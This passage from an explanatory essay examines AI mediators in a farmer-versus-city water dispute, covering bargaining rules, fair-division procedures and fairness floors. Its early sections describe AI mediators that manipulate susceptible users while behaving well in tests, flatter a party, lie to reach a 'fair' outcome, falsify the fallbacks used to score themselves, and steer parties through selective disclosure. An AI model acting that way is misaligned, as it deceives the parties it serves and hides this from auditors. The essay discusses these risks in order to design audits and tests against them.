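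The mediator would probably put more pressure on whichever side gives in more easily. To get both sides to sign, it can ask either the city or the farmers to give up 10 units. If the city's lawyers push back and the farmers don't, training will favour pressing the farmers. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, while behaving well with everyone else. A company that tested such a mediator on an average customer might therefore find nothing wrong.

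If the reward also counts satisfaction, flattery raises the reward too. The AI in the roommate study was too agreeable even without such a reward. In a mediation, flattery can mean telling the farmers that 45 units is a hard-won victory when the city would have accepted 85.

Training on simulated parties could make this worse. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, parties instructed to compromise accepted the outcome at least 98% of the time. A mediator trained on parties like these would get nearly the same reward whatever terms it proposed, so it would learn very little about which terms are good.

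People respond to such rewards too. Casella and colleagues had some participants act as mediators and paid them 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 for a proposal that a party refused. Even though these mediators earned most from agreement, deals were about 8 percentage points less common than with no mediator. The payments are not the only possible cause, because the mediators were inexperienced and, unlike the computer, couldn't commit to a rule.

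A mediator that aims for fairness has a different motive to mislead. Suppose it thinks the Nash solution, 65 units for the farmers, is fair, and the farmers are holding out for 80. It could tell them that the city will walk out if they ask for more than 65. That is false, since the city gains from any deal that gives the farmers less than 90, but the lie produces the outcome the mediator thinks is right. If the city wanted to give them only 50, the mediator would have as much reason to exaggerate what the canal can carry. A party that suspects this should discount what the mediator says about the other side, just as it would with a mediator that only wants a deal.

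The reward can also go wrong if the mediator supplies the fallbacks used to calculate its score. The city's fallback is 10 units, so an equal split would be the Nash solution if the farmers could also take only 10 units without a deal. A mediator that had pushed through an equal split could therefore make it look perfectly fair by recording the canal's capacity as 10 units instead of 40. Someone else should supply the fallbacks.

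Still, a stated standard makes this kind of steering easier to detect. If a mediator is supposed to aim for 65 units and its deals keep coming out at 50, an outsider can see that something is wrong, which the number of signed deals would not show.

### Which safeguards would help?

Publishing the standard helps limit steering but is not enough. In Salamanca's model, a mediator can favour one side and still be trustworthy because it commits in advance to a plan, known to both sides, for turning what it hears into recommendations. A promise to be neutral or fair is too vague to serve as such a plan. Here, an equal split would give the farmers 50 units, the Nash solution 65 and the egalitarian solution 73.3, so a mediator that can choose among them after hearing both sides can shift the farmers' share by more than 23 units.

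A published plan has limits. Salamanca found that no plan helps if the side that lacks information thinks the other will probably misrepresent the facts. A plan can also favour one side, so the parties need to see the plan itself, not just a statement that the mediator has no stake in the result. A rule for making proposals also doesn't control how the language model explains them. It could propose 65 units, as promised, but explain the proposal in a way that makes the farmers afraid to ask why.

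To detect whether an AI mediator is steering the parties, someone has to read its conversations with them. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that mediators from democracies are more credible, even when they favor neither side, because their news media are more likely to expose a lie. An AI mediator could gain credibility in a similar way by keeping complete records and letting an independent auditor read them. The auditor would have to keep the private talks confidential, or the parties would stop confiding in the mediator.

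A mediator can steer the parties with true statements, so the auditor should compare what it told each side as well as check for false statements. If it warned the farmers five times about silt in the canal but never mentioned the city's low tanks to the city, it treated the two sides unequally, even if everything it said was accurate. An audit after the signing helps these farmers only if the agreement lets them reopen it when the auditor finds that the mediator misled them.

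Independent advice works before anyone signs. An adviser who tells the farmers that the city can take only 10 units without a deal makes it much harder for the mediator to pass off 45 as a good offer. Kydd's result also suggests that the farmers can believe their own adviser when it tells them to settle, because it has no reason to want them to get less. The farmers could afford an AI adviser, but if it runs on the same model as the mediator, it may overlook the same problems and be swayed by the mediator's arguments.

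The parties could also choose their mediator, or use two if they don't trust any single one. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) reports that peace efforts are more likely to succeed when the mediators include some who favour each side, because this eases both sides' fears that the other will break its promises. The farmers and the city might each pick an AI mediator and require both to recommend a deal before anyone signs. The two systems could deadlock, though. Letting the parties choose also gives companies a reason to build mediators that cities like, because a city that mediates several disputes a year is a more valuable customer than a group of farmers who do it once.

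The easiest safeguard is to test the system before anyone uses it. Swapping the parties' names would catch a mediator that favours cities, but it would miss one that favours whoever writes like a lawyer. The tester should therefore also rewrite the farmers' messages in the city's style and the city's in the farmers', keeping the facts the same. If the farmers get 52 units in their own words and 65 when their messages are rewritten in a lawyer's style, the mediator is favouring the style.

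## Can one mediator serve both fairness and acceptance?

Even when a mediator is honest and treats both sides alike, one side may refuse to sign the deal the mediator considers fair. Builders can still pursue both fairness and acceptance by designing the mediator to improve a deal the parties have already made, let them choose a standard of fairness in advance, run a fair-division procedure whose result either side may refuse, or help with any deal above a published minimum.

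| Design | Who decides what is fair | What happens if the aims collide |
|---|---|---|
| Improving an existing deal | Nobody, apart from the parties in their first bargain | The first deal stands |
| Choosing the standard in advance | The parties, before the dispute | The rule binds them, or one side abandons it |
| Fair-division procedure | Whoever designed the procedure | Either side can refuse, and there is no deal |
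| Fairness floor | Whoever sets the floor | The mediator warns the parties or leaves |

### Improving a deal the parties already have

In 1985 Howard Raiffa of Harvard proposed an extra step for negotiators, the post-settlement settlement. Weiss describes it in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* as a pause before the parties carry out their deal, when they ask each other whether they could improve it. A neutral third party can look for improvements by talking to each side privately and drafting a new deal, which replaces the old one only if both sides accept it.

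People may be franker at this stage. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they agree on a price, she can mention the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale. An experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang supports this reasoning. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer would prefer, and it was also the cheapest for them. Only 42% recommended it before the auction, when doing so could have lowered the price, compared with 94% of the winners afterwards.

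Earlier software for this step had little success. In a 2016 study of Inspire, a web-based negotiation system, 163 pairs made deals that could have been better for both sides. Only 52 of these pairs entered the post-settlement phase, and 21 improved their deals. The system relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating and could not revise. People also had to reopen talks with each other to use its suggestions.

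Yang and Nyarko used a language model, GPT-4.1, as a mediator. They recruited 344 people online to bargain in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small-business owner wanted. In the control group, each pair's agreement was final. In the other group, the model read the deal and the chat, interviewed each side privately for three minutes and wrote a new proposal, which was binding only if both accepted it.

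Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. On scales from 1 to 7, people in this group were more satisfied with their final deal than the control group (5.64 compared with 4.90) and thought it fairer to both sides (5.55 compared with 4.84). But the proposal kept the original deal's price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal had terms besides the price, compared with only 12 of the 75 original deals.

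So people rated their deals as fairer even though the split of the money had hardly changed. If a buyer had talked the teacher into a bad price, the AI almost always kept that price. Keeping it is a sensible way to get both sides to accept, since any new price would be worse for one of them, but it doesn't help a party who did badly in the first bargain.

The high acceptance rate is also weak evidence that the new terms were valuable, because nobody scored the deals. Participants were told in the instructions that a bonus of up to $3 depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, and that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", so a longer contract may have looked like a better one. The control group had no comparable interview, so part of the rise in satisfaction may come from the attention participants received or from hearing that an improvement was on offer,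 as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. They also tested only one scenario, with low stakes, and did not check whether people would have valued the terms later.

Another reason for caution is that public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 29 of the 105 people who expressed a view on it wanted it. The AI had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it probably often raised the subject itself.

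In the river example, this design would help the desperate farmers who signed for 10 units and left the city with 30 more than it can use. If the city admits in its interview that it has water to spare, the mediator can propose that the farmers get those 30 units for a payment worth 15. This raises the farmers' utility from 10 to 25 and the city's from 120 to 135, but the gap between them stays at 110. The mediator could suggest that the city give up the water for nothing, but the city would have no reason to prefer that to the original deal.

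A city that expects this second step may even demand water it can't use so that it can sell the water back. The city also has less reason to be candid than the buyer of a web domain, who will probably never bargain with the seller again. If the farmers admit after signing that they were about to lose their crop, the city could use this against them in next year's negotiation. The mediator therefore has to keep the interviews confidential long after the deal.

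Still, looking for joint gains seems better than just pushing for a settlement. *Settlements and Resolutions* describes a 1994 study of divorce mediation by Kressel and his colleagues, in which a problem-solving style led to more deals with joint gains and better long-term relationships than a style aimed at settlement. Problem-solving may be easier with couples who already get along, but the result fits the other evidence that a mediator should ask what each side needs.

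### Choosing the standard first

Parties who can't agree on how many units each should get might find it easier to agree on a rule. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Van Damme (1986) studied a game in which the parties bargain over the rule. As Kıbrıs explains, each party names a bargaining rule. If the two rules select conflicting deals, the procedure removes every deal that gives a party more than its own rule gives it. It then applies both rules to the remaining deals, and repeats these steps until the two selected deals match or come arbitrarily close.

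Suppose neither side can take any water without a deal. The farmers name the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives them 62.5 units, and the city names the Nash solution, which gives each side 50. The procedure removes every deal that gives the farmers more than 62.5 units or the city more than 50. Fifty units each is still available and still has the highest product of gains, so the Nash solution stays where it is. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the best result each side could get, and those best results are now 62.5 for the farmers and 100 for the city. The new solution satisfies

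f / 62.5 = (200 − 2f) / 100,

so the farmers get 55.6 units. In the next two rounds their request falls to 52.6 and then 51.3, and it keeps approaching 50. Naming the more favourable rule has gained them nothing.

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, the parties may name only rules that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and sensitive to risk. A rule is sensitive to risk if a party does better when its opponent is more afraid of risk. Van Damme proved that, of the rules allowed, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both sides name it, neither can do better by switching to another. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached the same result with a game that allows every rule and any number of parties.

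The result of this approach depends heavily on how the procedure handles a disagreement, even though the standard of fairness seems to come from the parties instead of the mediator's builders. Van Damme's procedure removes the most ambitious deals, which changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) instead improves the fallback step by step. If the new fallback gives each side the smaller of the two amounts it would get under the proposed rules, the farmers are assured 50 units and the city 37.5. Both rules then divide the remaining 12.5 units equally, so the farmers get 56.25 instead of 50.

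*A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a procedure in which only the egalitarian solution, which gives the farmers 66.7 units, is always an equilibrium. Whoever picks the procedure can therefore decide the standard. The farmers and the city would have as much reason to fight over the procedure as over the water.

Van Damme's procedure can also waste water, a flaw that Naeve-Steinweg (1999) identified and tried to repair. Suppose each side names the solution that favors the other. The farmers name the Nash solution and ask for 50 units, while the city names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and asks for 37.5. Each gets what it asked for, which leaves 12.5 units unallocated.

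More importantly, the parties in these models already know what their dispute is about and can work out which rule suits them. The models don't cover parties who choose a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. Suppose two villages each have a well that yields 50 units, and in a bad year one of the wells fails, with equal chances for each. The villages could agree either to keep their own water or to share what is left. If the utility of water is its square root, sharing gives each village a utility of 5 in a bad year. Keeping their own water gives 7.1 to the village whose well still works and nothing to the other, an average of 3.5. Before they know whose well will fail, both villages should choose to share.

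The farmers and the city are not in this position, because although they don't know how dry next year will be, the farmers know they will be upstream and that the city can use only 60 units. Two of the claims rules, equal losses and the Talmudic rule, give the farmers the same share in a normal year, but equal losses gives them far more in a drought. Even in a wet year, the farmers will see that equal losses is better for them.

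An AI mediator could help the parties understand the rules by applying each one to fifty years of river records. But the parties would then learn whom each rule favours, and would lose the ignorance that makes an early choice fair. Hiding the results would be worse, because the parties would be consenting to something they didn't understand. The design therefore suits parties who could easily end up on either side of a dispute, such as members of a large irrigation association choosing a rule for all their future disputes.

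A conflict remains when the bad year comes, because the village with the working well now prefers to keep 50 units. If its earlier promise is legally binding, the neighbour gets 25 units, but the third party who applies the rule is acting as an arbitrator. If the promise isn't binding, the mediator can only remind the village of what it agreed to and why. That may be persuasive among neighbours, but it won't always be enough.

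### A fair division that either side may refuse

Adjusted winner, a procedure by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, produces a complete deal without requiring the parties to choose between theories of fairness. As NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains, each side privately divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it wants to get its way on each. Every issue goes to the side that put more points on it. The side that is then ahead gives up issues, or part of one, until both sides have the same total, each counted using the points that side assigned.

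Suppose the farmers and the city disagree about when the reservoir should release water, who gets the revenue from its power station and who controls fishing.

| Issue | Farmers' points | City's points | Who gets it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | 50 | 30 | Farmers |
| Power revenue | 35 | 40 | City |
| Fishing | 15 | 30 | City |

The farmers start with 50 points and the city with 70, so the city has to give something up. It should begin with the issue where a transfer costs it least for each point the farmers gain. For power revenue, the city loses 40/35, or about 1.14 points, for each point the farmers gain. For fishing it loses 30/15, or 2. It therefore hands over a fraction p of the power revenue, where

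50 + 35p = 70 − 40p.

This gives p = 4/15, or about 27%. The farmers decide the release timing and receive 27% of the power revenue, while the city keeps the fishing and the remaining 73%. Each side ends with about 59.3 points, compared with 50 if they had split every issue in half.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is always efficient, gives both sides equal points and splits at most one item. Its result is also envy-free, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's share. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a fallback of zero, Adjusted Winner gives both sides the same fraction of the best result they could have had.

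People seem to like procedures of this kind. In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer compared two similar procedures with divide-and-choose, in which one person makes the shares and the other picks. Participants largely preferred adjusted Knaster, one of the two similar procedures, to the alternatives.

But equal points don't mean equal benefits. Each side gets 100 points, which measure only how much it cares about one issue compared with the others. If the farmers' livelihoods are at stake while the city merely wants cheaper electricity, both can get 59.3 points but gain very different amounts. The procedure also doesn't account for what each side would have without a deal. If the farmers already control the release gates and collect half of the power revenue, they have 67.5 points and will refuse a deal that gives them 59.3. The mediator can propose something closer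 to what they already have, but it must then give up equal points.

Adjusted winner needs issues that the parties can separate, so that winning one doesn't change the value of winning another. This is a serious problem for a river, because releasing water in June for the farmers' crops leaves less to generate power in winter, so the value of winning the power revenue depends on the release timing. NYU warns that people must often bargain hard before they can use the procedure, to agree on what the issues are and what it means to win one. A mediator could help by having the parties work out the revenue under each timetable before they assign points.

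Some issues are also hard to split. Revenue is easy to divide, but control over fishing may not be, and nobody knows beforehand which issue the procedure will divide. NYU suggests that a mediator could announce the size of the two portions without revealing who gets the larger one, and ask the parties to work out what the split means in practice. Since either side could get the smaller portion, both have a reason to be fair.

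Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, suggest selling things that people can't divide and sharing the proceeds. In their example, a couple disagree about a watch, some art and a bag. Each person would get 52.8 points if they split the watch and 52 if they sold it, so they lose very little by selling. Parties in a river dispute have fewer chances to do this, because they may be able to sell fishing permits but not the date a reservoir releases its water.

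A party that knows the other side's points can also gain by lying. If the farmers know that the city will report 30, 40 and 30, they can report 32, 39 and 29. They still win the release timing, but they appear to care much less about it than they do, so the city has to compensate them with 48% of the power revenue. Measured by their true preferences, the farmers end up with 66.8 points and the city with 50.8.

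An honest party always keeps at least half of its points, as the city does here, but if both sides lie, both can do badly. In an example from NYU, Carol values a Matisse at 75 and a Picasso at 25, and Bob's values are the reverse. If both are honest, each gets 75 points. If both know the other's values and understate their favourite at 26, each gets the painting they like less, worth 25 points. Aziz and colleagues find that when lies settle into an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its own report, the division is still efficient and envy-free by the parties' true values, and their combined points are at least three quarters of the honest total. But their model assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, and parties who guess wrong about each other's strategy can end up like Bob and Carol.

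A leak from the private interviews would therefore be damaging. NYU considers manipulation impractical because people rarely know each other's points exactly. But a city could ask an AI system to estimate the farmers' points from years of public statements, and a village without such a system would be easier to exploit.

Builders can also use the procedure after a negotiation rather than in place of one. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023) modifies adjusted winner to improve deals already negotiated. This could correct a weak party's poor result, but a stronger party that is free to refuse has no reason to accept less than it got in the first deal.

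### A floor under the deal

When neither side can take water alone, every bargaining and claims rule except seniority gives the farmers between 40 and 70 of the 100 units. A builder could therefore set minimums of 40 units for the farmers and 30 for the city. The mediator would help the parties reach any agreement they want that meets both minimums, and would warn them or withdraw if an agreement gave either side less.

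Somebody still has to set the floor. A legislature could set it, for instance by reserving enough drinking water for every household, or the parties could set it at the start of the talks. If the company that sells the mediator sets the floor alone, it should at least publish that floor before the talks begin.

A warning leaves the decision with the parties. If the farmers are about to sign for 10 units, the mediator can tell them common methods of division would give them at least 40, ask why they are willing to accept so little, and suggest independent advice. This helps most if the farmers have misjudged their position, and does little if they already know the deal is bad but also know their crop will die without it.

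Withdrawal puts pressure on the city, but it can hurt the farmers. If the mediator leaves, the city may raise its offer to 40 units to bring it back, the talks may collapse, or the two sides may sign the same deal without a mediator. Let q be the chance of a better offer and r the chance of a collapse. The farmers gain 30 units in the first case and lose 10 in the second, so on average withdrawal changes what they get by

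30q − 10r.

This is positive if q is more than a third of r. But the first 10 units may save the farm, while the next 30 only make it more comfortable. If the farmers' utility is the square root of their water, they gain as much utility by going from 10 units to 40 as they lose by going from 10 to zero. Withdrawal then helps them only if it is more likely to lead to a better offer than to a collapse. A city with a second reservoir may be happy to let the talks collapse.

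Staying also has a downside, because a mediator's involvement can make an unfair deal look respectable. The farmers may be slower to challenge it, a judge may be less willing to set it aside, and the next village downstream may hear that 10 units is standard. The risk could be greater with an AI, since participants in the South Korean experiment rated AI-written proposals as fairer than human ones.

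Whether a mediator should help with an unfair deal depends largely on who would suffer from it and whether they have agreed to it. If the farmers understand the terms, have not been deceived or threatened, and would be worse off without a deal, the mediator should usually warn them and then help. Walking out would protect the mediator's reputation but hurt the farmers. The mediator can still limit the harm by proposing a deal that lasts only one season.

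The case for leaving is much stronger when the victim can't refuse the deal, such as a fishing village that would lose its wetland. Susskind had such cases in mind when he advised mediators to leave. The farmers would sign because they need water, but that need doesn't give them the right to sign away the village's livelihood. A mediator is also right to withdraw if one side obtained the other's consent by lying or threats and won't correct this, because the wronged party's signature would no longer show that the deal is better than its true fallback.

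A rigid floor can hurt the side it is meant to protect. Suppose the farmers build a canal that lets them take 75 units without a deal, leaving the city with 10 and wasting the rest. They will sign only if they get more than 75, so the city must get less than 25, below its floor of 30. A mediator that refuses every deal below the floor would leave the city with 10 units when it could have had almost 25. The mediator should warn the city and point out that the canal is the problem, but it shouldn't stop the city from getting the extra water.

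A published floor may also become the usual offer. If the city knows the mediator will object to anything below 40 units for the farmers, it may open with 40 and refuse to go higher, although the farmers could have bargained for 50. To reduce this risk, the mediator has to keep looking for better terms above the floor and make clear that meeting the floor doesn't make a deal fair.

Finally, withdrawal is an empty threat if the city can easily switch to an AI mediator with no floor. A new chatbot is available in minutes, while a human mediator whom both sides have trusted for months is hard to replace. The threat is stronger if the parties need something from this mediator. Under the Singapore Convention, for example, a party that wants a court to enforce a settlement has to show that it came from mediation, and the mediator's signature is one way to do so. The convention covers only international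 commercial disputes, but a water ministry could adopt a similar rule at home and register a deal only if an approved mediator has signed it. The city could still switch mediators, but every approved one would apply the same floor.
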